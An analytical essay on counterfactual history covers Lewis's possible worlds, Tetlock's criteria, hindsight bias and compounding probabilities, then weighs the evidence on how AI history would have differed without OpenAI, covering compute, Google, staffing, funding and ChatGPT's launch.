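Many historians distrust questions about histories that never happened, such as whether OpenAI's rivals would have taken longer. E. H. Carr, in *What Is History?* (1961), dismissed such questions as a parlour game. He suspected that the people who dwell on them are mostly those who dislike what actually happened, such as opponents of the Russian Revolution. Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany, made a fuller case in *Altered Pasts* (2013). He also complains of wishful thinking, but his best argument is that writers of alternative history are inconsistent. They insist that chance or one person's decision could have changed everything, then describe decades of consequences as if chance and decisions no longer mattered.

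The usual reply is that historians can't avoid counterfactuals, because a claim about causes implies one. The philosopher Daniel Nolan makes a similar argument in *Why historians (and everyone else) should care about counterfactuals* (2013). In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, gives the end of the Cold War as an example. After 1991, American conservatives said that Ronald Reagan had won it, while liberals said that the Soviet economy was collapsing anyway. Both sides thought they were stating facts, but they were relying on guesses about what would have happened if Jimmy Carter had beaten Reagan in 1980. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2009) adds that counterfactual thought experiments expose assumptions that people take for granted.

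An event can cause an outcome that would have happened without it, which complicates this reply. Bell's work led to the first telephones on sale, but the telephone would very probably have come without him. But a historian who wants to know how much a cause mattered still has to judge whether something else would have produced the same outcome, and that is also a counterfactual question.

### The closest possible world

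In *Counterfactuals* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of what a counterfactual means. A possible world is a complete way that things could have gone. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but not C. For example, "If she had struck the match, it would have lit" can be true even though there are worlds in which she strikes a wet match and it doesn't light. If the match was in fact dry, those worlds differ from ours in an extra way, so they are further from it and do not count against the claim.

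The answer then depends on what "closer" means. Kit Fine, another philosopher, raised an objection in 1975 using the claim that if President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. That seems true if the button worked, yet a world in which a wire fails and life goes on seems far more like ours than a world in ruins. Lewis replied in 1979 that the closest world matches ours exactly until shortly before Nixon presses the button, departs from it through one small breach of natural law, and obeys the laws from then on. Whether later events resemble ours counts for little or nothing, so overall resemblance is the wrong standard.

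On Lewis's account, if we imagine removing an inventor from history, any replacement has to come from the causes at work after that change. We have no reason to expect a replacement just because one would keep later history similar to ours. People often assume that somebody else filled the gap because they picture our own world with one person missing, but Lewis's account rules out this argument for inevitability.

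Sometimes no single possible world is closest to ours. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, for example, it is no better to answer that both would have been French than that both would have been Italian. On Lewis's account, we can say only that they might have been French and might have been Italian. Most questions about the history of technology also have many roughly equal candidates, so a probability is a better answer than a flat "would".

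### Rules for building an alternative

Lewis explained what makes a counterfactual true, but historians also need a way to tell good counterfactuals from bad ones. Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed criteria for this in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). A useful example is the question of when somebody would have tested an atomic bomb without the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that began in 1942 and tested the first bomb in July 1945.

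A reliable judgment about an alternative history first requires being clear about what changes and which outcome is being judged. "Without the Manhattan Project" could mean that American physicists never studied nuclear fission, or that they studied it but the government never paid for factories to make bomb material. A clearer version is that American officials decide in 1942 that a bomb cannot be ready in time to affect the war, and leave the physicists with small laboratory budgets. The outcome also has to be specific, such as the first bomb test by any country.

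That antecedent also fits well with Tetlock and Belkin's rule that an alternative should change as little history as possible. German officials reached much the same conclusion in 1942, so we need only suppose that the Americans read some uncertain estimates differently. Supposing that nobody had discovered fission by then would mean changing the work of laboratories in several countries. However, a change can also be too small to affect the outcome much. In 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible, and the chairman of the American uranium committee locked the report in his safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States, discovered this and lobbied his American colleagues. We can easily imagine him staying at home, but leading American officials were also getting the British findings by other routes, so his absence might have delayed the American project by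 only months.

The assumptions in a counterfactual must also be compatible with one another, which Tetlock and Belkin call cotenability. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years after the United States, but that date depended on the Manhattan Project. The Soviet bomb was a close copy of an American one, based partly on information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviets. Stalin also gave the work top priority only after Hiroshima. Without the project, there would have been no design to steal and no bombing of Hiroshima, so we can't assume that the Soviets would still have had a bomb in 1949.

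An alternative should also fit established theory and the available statistics. Nothing in physics meant that only Americans could build a bomb, but the American project cost about $2 billion, which few countries could have spent. The relevant statistics include how long later programmes took. The Soviet Union needed four years from August 1945, Britain less than six from its decision in January 1947, and China nearly ten from January 1955. These times are probably too short for a first bomb, because all three countries already knew that one would work. They also leave out countries that started programmes and gave up.

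Finally, a good counterfactual has implications we can check against what happened. If Soviet physicists could have built a bomb by the mid-1950s without stolen plans, they should have been able to design one themselves. They showed they could in 1951, when they tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than their copy of the American bomb. This gives the counterfactual some support, although they had already seen the American design by then.

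Together, the rules eliminate 1949 as an estimate and make a delay of only a few months look unlikely. A first test in the 1950s seems a fair guess, but 1948 or 1965 would not break any of the rules, so careful people can follow them all and still disagree by a decade or more. The rule about theory also gives people with strong theories considerable room to reach the answer they already favoured.

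### Hindsight

People judging an alternative history usually know what really happened, and this affects their judgment more than they realize. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in experiments published in 1975. He gave students a short account of a little-known conflict, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four ways it could have ended. He did not tell some students the ending, and he told each of the other groups that a different one of the four had occurred. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the events in the account.

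Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. Students who had read that the ending was a stalemate followed by a peace settlement gave that outcome 27 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among those who did not know the ending. The effect occurred even when the ending they read was false. The ending also changed which facts in the account they thought important.

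In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the ending but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still gave the reported ending too high a probability. In a third, students who knew the ending overestimated how well others who didn't know it would have predicted it. So warning people about hindsight or asking them to ignore the outcome is not enough.

Hindsight also distorts people's memory of their own predictions. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972 and later asked them to recall their predictions. When people believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had.

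Later reviews that combined many such experiments found that the effect is real but usually modest. It favours claims of inevitability, because an outcome that seems to have been likely all along also seems likely to have happened without any particular person. Asking people to explain how a different outcome could have happened tends to reduce the effect. But studies of experts have shown that this remedy can cause a new problem.

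### Experts and their theories

Expertise does not remove these errors. Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists for a book published in 2005. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) lists overconfidence, hindsight bias and self-serving counterfactual reasoning among his findings. In the *Fireside Chat*, Tetlock says that events the experts rated 85 per cent likely happened roughly 65 or 70 per cent of the time.

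In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) studied how professional observers of world politics judge claims that history nearly went another way. Experts who were strongly committed to a general law of politics and who liked questions to have settled answers were more likely to reject such claims when they threatened the experts' own explanations of what happened. For example, someone who believes that nuclear weapons reliably prevent war has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 could easily have ended in war.

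Experts aren't necessarily wrong to judge alternative histories by their theories, since a theory with strong evidence behind it should affect what we think could have happened. But *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses* (Tetlock, 1998) found that experts applied close calls inconsistently, which is evidence of bias. They dismissed close calls that undermined their view of the past, but welcomed them when one of their own predictions had failed, which let them say they had been "almost right". Experts who liked simple, settled answers did both more than others. Anyone who has publicly argued that technology is inevitable, or that founders change history, faces the same temptation.

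Imagining alternatives in detail can correct this. Tetlock and Lebow found that many experts could surprise themselves by thinking through a what-if scenario. But the more effort experts put into exploring such scenarios, the more they risked assigning too much probability to too many of them.

In one of their experiments, experts judged how likely peaceful and more violent endings had been as the Cuban missile crisis went on. Some first divided the violent endings into finer categories, for instance by whether the fighting would have spread beyond Cuba. This made violence as a whole seem more probable, although dividing a set of possibilities does not add to it. Their estimates for peace and violence could then total more than 100 per cent, which is logically inconsistent.

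The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found the same effect in 1994, in a study unrelated to history. They asked some students to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58 per cent. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and gave 22, 18 and 33 per cent, which add up to 73 per cent for the same set of deaths. Each named cause brings to mind examples that the general label does not.

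Asking "Why did it happen?" makes people overestimate the probability of the actual outcome, and asking "How else could it have gone?" makes them overestimate the probability of the alternatives. Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking both questions and adjusting the answers until they are consistent. Suppose an expert gives the actual outcome 80 per cent and a detailed list of alternatives 45 per cent. The total is 125 per cent, and scaling both down in proportion gives 64 and 36 per cent. These figures are coherent but not necessarily accurate, because one of the original estimates may have been much more inflated than the other.

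### Worlds that can run twice

Counterfactual claims about history cannot be checked against outcomes as weather forecasts can. After a few hundred forecasts of a 70 per cent chance of rain, anyone can check how often it rained, but alternative events left no documents, prices or witnesses because they did not occur. The formula for counterfactual delay takes the difference between the expected date with a laboratory and the expected date without it. Forecasters can test their estimates of the first date by making many predictions about the actual world, but they have no such test for the second.

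In medicine and some areas of policy, randomised trials avoid the problem by including a control group. Tetlock describes counterfactual history as an imaginary control group for situations with little data.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, tried to work around the missing record with a programme called FOCUS. It started from the premise that people draw lessons from failures by judging what would have worked better, but that hardly anyone had measured how often those judgments are right. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* says that there was therefore little evidence that the usual lessons are correct. The programme was planned to start in July 2018, according to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA*.

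FOCUS used simulated worlds, including the strategy game *Civilization V*. Teams judged, for example, whether the Incas and the Swedes would go to war. Like real history, the game is complicated, depends on earlier events and includes chance, but its software can also produce the alternative history, so organisers could mark answers right or wrong. According to IARPA, hundreds of people took part, and the programme helped analysts say correctly how history would have differed if someone had acted otherwise. IARPA's summary gives no accuracy figures, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. Tetlock, who took part, called it a "leap of faith" to assume that skill in a simulated world would carry over to the real one.

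*Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) describes another such attempt, a project by DARPA, the American defence research agency, that built four simulated societies with hidden causes to test the methods of social science. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a game modelled on the *Civilization* series, to test language models. The models read a report on a game at turn 60 and answer questions about later turns. For a counterfactual question, the researchers copy the saved game, change something, let the altered game continue and score the answer against what happens.

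Lee and colleagues have tried two changes to their games so far: switching a civilisation's government to a republic, and giving a civilisation 500 gold. All nine models had a positive average gain on both, between 0.013 and 0.062 on the researchers' measure. Lee and colleagues call these trials demonstrations, not a full test. They also asked ten people questions about future values in the unaltered games. The group's combined answers were little better than spreading the probability evenly over all the options.

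Ordinary forecasts in the same games quickly became less accurate as they looked further ahead. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25. The nine models averaged 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead but 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, where they would have done better to answer 50 per cent every time. The models included GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Judgments about a counterfactual that runs for many years after the change face a similar problem, and nobody can find out afterwards how wrong they were.

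As with the imagined reruns of OpenAI's history, comparing one run of each version is not enough, because the two may differ only by luck. Lee and colleagues propose running the same Freeciv starting position many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against the share of runs in which an event occurs. Even so, Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, while real governments and companies learn from each other and change their plans.

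### Forecasters without hindsight

Another approach is to test language models on real past events without giving them the outcomes. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,417 questions about such events and a fixed collection of 15 million documents. Models can research the questions and answer them as if the events were still to come. This works only if a model's training data ends before the events. The paper excludes Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, because it showed signs of having been trained on the answers.

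This method tests predictions made without hindsight, but only predictions about what actually happened. It could still help indirectly with counterfactuals. A forecaster who accurately answers hundreds of questions about what followed a certain date probably understands the forces at work then, so their judgments about what would have followed a small change deserve more trust. How much more trust is unclear, because someone can learn to predict a trend without knowing what keeps it going.

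Some researchers have gone further and trained models only on old text. The largest, Talkie, learned from books, newspapers, patents and other English-language texts published before about 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) explains that asking a modern model to pretend it is 1930 isn't enough, because modern models do not reliably keep later knowledge out of their answers, much as Fischhoff's students could not ignore an ending they had read.

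In an experiment with 240 participants, Yakura and colleagues had some people talk to Talkie and others to a recent model. Those who talked to Talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral. The experiment tested how the conversations changed people's views of the past, not whether the model's judgments about the past are correct. Yakura and colleagues warn that a model of this kind does not establish what people in 1930 believed. Surviving texts are a selection, and millions of people left none.

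In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, Wilkens (2026) wants to use language models to simulate literary histories that did not happen, such as a twentieth century without James Joyce. That simulation would need a model that lacks both Joyce's books and everything other writers learned from them. Researchers can make a model stop discussing a subject, but Wilkens reports that no existing method makes a model behave as if it had never learned about that subject. Training a new model only on old text separates the periods better, but the model is usually less capable, and its training data can still contain later knowledge.

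If somebody solved these problems and trained an excellent model only on text from 2015 or earlier, the model would have no hindsight, which would give it an advantage over any living expert. But its description of a world without a particular laboratory would still be a forecast about a history that left no record. It might also repeat mistakes that most people made in 2015, since it would have learned from what they wrote.

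The mathematicians Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, propose to build many histories instead of reconstructing one. They would set up communities of AI agents with different abilities, concepts and standards, let each develop its own mathematics and compare the results. If most communities arrived at the same concept, that would suggest it is robust, while a concept found in only a few would look more like an accident of human history. Experiments like this could test part of the dispute about contingency in science. The agents would have to start without human mathematics, though, or their agreement might only reflect what they had all read. Hadari and Koberda also leave aside money, institutions and equipment for now, which strongly affect when a discovery is made.

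### Long chains

Evans's complaint about decades of confident consequences has a simple mathematical form. Consider a story that begins with Britain staying out of the war in 1914. Germany defeats France, so the German monarchy survives, so Hitler remains unknown, so there is no second world war, so nobody hurries to build an atomic bomb. Each step may seem quite likely. But if each has an 80 per cent chance, and the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is

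0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

If a counterfactual history has five steps, each judged on its own to be 80 per cent likely, and the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is about 33 per cent. The history is then twice as likely to be wrong somewhere as to be right throughout. If the steps tend to succeed or fail together, the chance that all five happen can be as high as 80 per cent, and if they tend to exclude one another, it can be as low as zero. But if 80 per cent is the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened, multiplication gives 33 per cent without assuming independence. A careful author should estimate the steps this way.

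Overconfidence makes judgments about long chains of events even less reliable. An expert who gives each of five steps an 85 per cent chance will calculate a 44 per cent chance that all five happen. If such steps happen only 70 per cent of the time, as Tetlock's results for experts might suggest, the correct figure is 17 per cent.

A longer story often feels more convincing. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. A second group rated a Soviet invasion of Poland together with such a break as more than three times as likely, on average. The combination can't be more likely than the break alone, because every case of an invasion and a break is also a case of a break. But the invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to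 imagine.

The multiplication applies to only one route, however, and other causes can lead to the same outcome. If the story about 1914 fails at some step, an unrelated cause might still mean that there is no hurry to build a bomb. If that happens in half of the cases where the story fails, the chance of there being no hurry is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.5, or about 66 per cent, although the chance of the story itself is still 33 per cent.

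Backups at each step can also make an unreliable chain fairly reliable. If each step fails 20 per cent of the time, but something else does the same job in half of those cases, the step succeeds 90 per cent of the time and a chain of five succeeds 59 per cent of the time. If the backup works in four cases out of five, those figures rise to 96 and 82 per cent.

This counts against a common argument for contingency as well as against elaborate alternative histories. Multiplying the probabilities of the lucky meetings, narrow votes and chance discoveries behind an invention gives only the tiny chance that it would come about in exactly that way. Estimating the chance that it would come about at all also requires knowing what would probably have happened if any of those events had gone differently.

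## What the record supports about a world without OpenAI

A world without OpenAI can mean at least three things: the founders never started the laboratory in 2015, it ran out of money around 2018 or 2019, or it carried on much as it did but did not release ChatGPT in November 2022. The later the change, the more of OpenAI's work would already have existed. OpenAI had published its first GPT model by the end of 2018 and finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, so the technology would have existed even if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

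Evidence about one of these changes may be of little use for another. Google's alarm after ChatGPT, for instance, is good evidence about the effect of the launch, but not about whether Google needed OpenAI's example in 2018.

### Was computing power the bottleneck?

If computing power were the only thing holding back language models, any laboratory that could afford the chips should have built them soon after the chips appeared. Barnett and colleagues found a two-year wait for GPT-4, but that figure depends on their estimate that the necessary computing power became available around 2020. They infer this date from Nvidia's revenue without showing their working. Such an inference has to convert sales into chips and chips into calculations per second, and assume what share of the world's chips a single laboratory could obtain.

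The estimated date depends heavily on the share of all chips that one laboratory is assumed to be able to use. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, according to the research institute Epoch AI, and at that rate it takes nearly three years to grow tenfold. Assuming that a laboratory could use a tenth of all chips rather than a hundredth therefore makes the estimated date almost three years earlier.

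A rough check supports about 2020 as the date when a company could have bought enough chips to train GPT-4. According to unconfirmed outside estimates, the training took about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running for about three months. The A100 went on sale in 2020. At $10,000 each, 25,000 of them would have cost $250 million, or about 4 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the year to January 2021. A year or two earlier, a buyer would have needed around 60,000 of the slower previous chip, costing about a fifth of Nvidia's annual data-centre sales. Google might have been ready sooner because it designed its own AI chips, which Nvidia's sales don't include.

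The same reasoning gives a longer gap for GPT-3, which needed only about one sixty-fifth of the computation estimated for GPT-4. If Nvidia's total also grew 2.3-fold a year before 2019, enough computing power for GPT-3 was available by about 2015, some five years before OpenAI published the model in May 2020. Technical limits explain part of that gap. The transformer dates from 2017, and in July of that year Sutskever wrote, in emails OpenAI later released, that until very recently nobody could use many graphics processors together to run an experiment faster. But the design and much of the hardware existed for nearly three years before GPT-3, so the two-year wait for GPT-4 depends partly on choosing GPT-4 as the milestone.

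A comparison of companies supports the same conclusion. In the July 2017 email, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, a Google AI laboratory, had around 100,000 graphics processors, while OpenAI had 600. He may have exaggerated to win funding, but even a tenth of that number would be more than sixteen times what OpenAI had. Musk testified in 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, with "no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also had an interest in saying so, because he was suing OpenAI, the counterbalance he had funded as its founding donor. But if he was even roughly right, hardware can't explain why OpenAI built GPT-3 before Google did.

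A rich company with large data centres could still lack the engineering skill to use them for training language models. In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates about BERT, a language model from Google. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott, 2019) reports that Microsoft had the published design but took about six months to train the larger version, because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Scott thought Microsoft was several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning. He was arguing for an investment in OpenAI, but his account is good evidence because he was admitting a weakness in private to people who could check it.

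The record strongly suggests that the chips needed to train GPT-3 would have been ready at about the same time without OpenAI, which was too small a customer in the 2010s to affect supply. There is much weaker evidence that another lab would have promptly used them to build a similar model.

### Did people expect language models to matter?

OpenAI was slow to put language at the centre of its plans. In 2017 Sutskever expected convincing chatbots within three years, but he thought general machine intelligence would come through self-play, in which programs improve by competing against each other in simulated worlds. In January 2018 Brockman still called self-play the "credible path". The first GPT model came out in June 2018, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research service. Six months later, Altman began an update to Musk with a Dota tournament and demonstrations of a robot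 hand, then mentioned fast progress on language and the hope of "a good dialogue bot" the next year.

OpenAI selected and partly redacted these emails for a legal dispute about money and control, so they may understate its work on language. But if OpenAI's leaders had already believed in 2017 that a larger text predictor was the way forward, they would surely have said so when asking for money.

The idea that bigger models work better was public by December 2017, when researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported that the errors of language models and several other systems fell predictably as the models and their training data grew. *AI and Compute*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that OpenAI's researchers measured in 2018 how fast the largest models' use of computing power was growing.

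Fewer people were willing to spend heavily on the idea. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 1.5 billion for GPT-2. Scott told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that when Microsoft was deciding whether to invest in OpenAI, most of its staff were "very skeptical" of OpenAI's claims (O'Brien, 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*). Scott himself had dismissed the leading laboratories while they were competing on game-playing AI, but changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure for language.

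As with Carlson's photocopier, many companies wanted the result, in this case software that handled language better, but very few were trying to get it by making one text predictor a hundred times larger. This is moderately good evidence that GPT-3 arrived sooner because of OpenAI. The evidence would be stronger if records showed that Google had considered a similar training run and turned it down, but no such record has come to light.

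### What had rivals built?

Google published BERT in October 2018, four months after the first GPT. The larger version had 340 million parameters, about three times as many as GPT, and Google soon used it in its products. Scott reported that one measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just risen by ten percentage points because of models like BERT. But BERT was built to fill in missing words and could not write at length. OpenAI's work also influenced BERT, whose designers made the smaller version the same size as GPT to compare the two.

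Google continued to build larger models before GPT-3 appeared. Its T5 model of October 2019 had 11 billion parameters, seven times as many as GPT-2. In January 2020 it described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. These two models are the best evidence that Google was already heading in the same direction as OpenAI, although both came after GPT-2.

Later models were larger still. DeepMind's Gopher, published in December 2021, had 280 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM, published in April 2022, had 540 billion. These models show that Google could match OpenAI's technology before ChatGPT came out, but they are poor evidence about a world without OpenAI because researchers had already seen what GPT-3 could do.

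Character.AI, a small company, may be the most informative rival to consider for the launch of ChatGPT. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on Google's chatbots, left in 2021 to found it. The company released its chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Google's caution therefore did not keep its technology from the public entirely, because frustrated employees could leave and find investors. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, had also trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022.

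### Would the staff have done similar work elsewhere?

Many of OpenAI's researchers would have stayed in the field without it. Fortune (2023) reports that Musk persuaded Sutskever to join OpenAI in 2015 rather than stay at Google. In January 2018 Brockman listed the field's main breakthroughs. He noted that Sutskever had worked on one of them, machine translation, at Google, and that two others came from graduate students who had since joined OpenAI. He also wrote that OpenAI lost people almost only over pay, so its rivals evidently wanted the same researchers and could afford them.

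These people are less likely to have worked on the same project. Sutskever wrote that DeepMind allowed its researchers 50 graphics processors each for exploratory work, and that heavy use at Google Brain reduced DeepMind's share. According to Scott, Microsoft's core deep learning teams were very small, and their ambitions "have also been constrained". A researcher whose idea needed a lot of computing power would have had to compete for it with many other projects. Also, not all of OpenAI's important staff were headed for a large company. Alec Radford, the lead author of the first GPT paper, had come from a small start-up.

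In terms of the delay model, rivals would probably have hired much of OpenAI's talent but been less willing than OpenAI was to concentrate it on one expensive experiment. The evidence that they would have hired the talent is fairly good. Their lower willingness to concentrate it is an inference from how they allocated their resources, and a persuasive researcher might have changed that allocation.

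### Did OpenAI's success speed rivals up?

Without OpenAI, Microsoft would still have had a reason to worry about Google's AI, though it would have had no independent laboratory of the same kind to back. Confino (2024) describes Scott's email, whose subject line mentions OpenAI, as the start of Microsoft's investment in AI. But the evidence Scott gives for his alarm is nearly all about Google, including BERT, the search engine and the automatic suggestions in Gmail.

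Google declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Google already had the technology, so the speed of its response is strong evidence that the launch brought its own release forward. It is less certain that the launch had a larger effect on the whole field. AI Now Institute's *AI Generated Business* (2024) notes that Nvidia's market value rose from $418 billion in 2022 to more than $3 trillion in 2024, as demand for its chips grew. The journalist Brian Merchant describes OpenAI as the driving force that most, if not all, of the new AI companies are reacting to, copying or feeding off.

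Karan Girotra, a Cornell Tech professor whom O'Brien interviewed, suggests how a single company could have had this effect. Investing in AI was a gamble when OpenAI began, but is now ordinary investment "in something we know works". A successful product reduces the risk for everyone who comes afterwards. The main rival explanation is that language models were good enough by 2022 for any popular product to set off the same rush. In that case, the boom would have happened without OpenAI, but at a different time.

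### How the answers differ

If OpenAI had never existed, Google, DeepMind and others would have had seven years before 2022 to hire the people who joined it and develop large language models themselves, but without GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 as examples. We can be confident that somebody would eventually have built such models, because Google had strong reasons to improve its language software and was already making it larger. When this would have happened is much less certain, because GPT came out in June 2018 and could have influenced every rival system we can examine after that date.

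The record is mixed on whether OpenAI nearly ran out of money. On 20 September 2017, Musk told its leaders that he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. Altman testified at the trial that Musk had ended quarterly donations of $5 million, leaving OpenAI extremely little time before its money ran out. He said that he and Brockman then raised about $50 million from charitable donors (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). But in December 2018, Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth".

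Both statements may be accurate, since donations could have arrived between the two dates. But Altman also had a reason to sound secure when writing to a critic who might help raise money, and a reason to stress the danger when defending the switch to a for-profit business in court. Musk gave a total of roughly $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. California Insider reports that Altman testified this was 28 per cent of the nonprofit's funding from 2015 to 2020. If both figures are right, total funding in that period was about $136 million, a small part of the $1 billion that donors had promised.

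OpenAI had other possible sources of money. In January 2018 Brockman reported that the people he had talked to had a "very large appetite" for investing in OpenAI rather than donating to it. OpenAI would have closed only if those investors had refused as well, so a poorer OpenAI seems more plausible than a bankrupt one. Outside estimates put GPT-3's final training run at around $5 million at cloud prices, excluding staff and failed experiments, whereas Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. A poorer OpenAI might have managed to build GPT-3 but would have had little hope of building GPT-4.

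If OpenAI had closed at the end of 2018, its staff would have taken their experience to other laboratories, which could already read the GPT paper. Language models would probably have been delayed less than if OpenAI had never existed. However, rivals could have read the paper and still decided not to pay for anything like GPT-3, which is roughly what the sceptics at Microsoft would have done.

Without the release of ChatGPT, AI models would have been almost the same at first. Developers had been able to use GPT-3 since 2020, OpenAI had GPT-4 ready to turn into a product, and Character.AI was already open to the public. One of these companies would probably have released a popular chatbot, though none was certain to catch on as ChatGPT did. Later models are harder to predict because they depended on investment that ChatGPT helped to attract.

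### Alternative histories that people have proposed

Some people think Google would have released a language model product even without OpenAI, because language models were useful and impressive, and most companies that had one would have wanted to sell it. Others think Google would have waited, since PaLM was probably the most powerful language model in the world for a time and Google did not release it as a product. The second view has better evidence for 2022. But a company's caution can end quickly when it sees a chance to make money or when staff leave to start a competitor, so Google's decision not to release PaLM is weak evidence that it would have held back permanently.

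OpenAI's effect on later systems depends on what limits progress. If only the price of computing matters, OpenAI made early language models arrive sooner but did not change when more advanced systems will arrive. If progress depends instead on new ideas and on expensive bets that few people will make, OpenAI brought forward everything that builds on its bet. Those who use these accounts admit that both are simplifications, and the truth probably lies between them. A late start might also have led to faster progress afterwards, as it does in the delay model when chips keep improving. The evidence on GPT-3 suggests that bets were important, while the calculation for GPT-4 suggests that computing power mattered more, at least once GPT-3 had shown that the method worked.

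Many participants in these debates belong to the AI risk community, some of whose members helped start or fund OpenAI. These backers would bear less responsibility if OpenAI made little difference to when modern AI arrived. People who opposed OpenAI, or who want credit for foreseeing the danger, have a reason to think it made a large difference.

Other accounts are stories rather than arguments. One removes DeepMind, Anthropic and the best-known early writers on AI risk along with OpenAI. Cloud companies sell language models as dull office software, nobody talks about general intelligence, and laboratories discover the value of scale late, when chips are plentiful. Progress then speeds up with hardly anyone watching for dangers. The account includes a warning that none of this is evidence. It is a useful reminder that a later start need not be safer, but it changes too many things to isolate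 OpenAI's effect.

The 2026 essay *The ChatGPT Moment* imagines only that OpenAI never launched ChatGPT. In this scenario, Google holds back to protect its search business, and AI remains a tool of insurers, employers and security agencies that ordinary people never use themselves. Progress is slower, and other kinds of AI receive more money. The essay makes a reasonable argument about search but mostly narrates the rest without arguing for it. The scenario also depends on nobody else releasing a popular AI product for years. That seems unlikely, because several image generators, as well as Character.AI, had opened to the public by the autumn of 2022.

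### The form AI took

OpenAI may have changed what AI is like even if it barely changed when AI arrived. In OpenAI's anniversary post, Altman claims that the company's practice of releasing early versions, so that society and the technology could adapt to each other, was controversial at first and has become "the industry standard". He has an obvious interest in the claim, but it is plausible for free public chatbots, given how quickly Google changed course. The chat format was less original, since Meena and LaMDA were both chatbots and computer scientists had been writing programs that hold conversations since the 1960s.

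In June 2020, OpenAI began offering developers access to GPT-3 through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Google and Microsoft were already selling translation and image recognition through APIs, so without OpenAI they would very probably have sold language models the same way.

OpenAI probably had more influence on what laboratories publish. In January 2018 Brockman hoped that its example would keep others "honest and open". But OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, out of concern about misuse, and in 2023 it did not disclose GPT-4's size or how it was built. The *Washington Post* reported that Google had also already become more secretive, telling its researchers in February 2023 to share papers only after the work had gone into products. The timing suggests that Google was reacting to ChatGPT, but companies often stop publishing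 when research starts to make money, and another popular chatbot could have had the same effect.

OpenAI's corporate structure depended most on its founders' personal choices. Musk had doubts about the nonprofit in November 2015, before the announcement, and suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. In September 2017 he had a public benefit corporation registered as OpenAI's possible successor, and he later wanted to merge the laboratory into Tesla. DeepMind's founders also sought more independence from Google for years, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had failed. Any of Musk's alternatives could have happened, and a large AI company under the control of a nonprofit was far from inevitable. At the trial, Musk's side argued that charity could have paid for the research, while Altman said that it could not have raised enough, but both sides had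 an interest in the answers they gave.

Public attention to AI risk is harder to attribute to OpenAI. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had already made the subject well known among technologists in 2014. ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought it to a far larger audience, and in March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. OpenAI's releases caused that attention, but another system with similar abilities might have caused the same alarm. If so, OpenAI changed when the alarm came but didn't give society any more warning before more dangerous systems arrived.

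### Claims and confidence

| Claim | Supporting evidence | Strongest rival explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips for GPT-3 and GPT-4 would have existed at about the same dates without OpenAI | OpenAI was a tiny customer in 2017, and many others were buying chips | Orders from OpenAI and Microsoft may have affected supply by 2022 | High for GPT-3, fairly high for GPT-4 |
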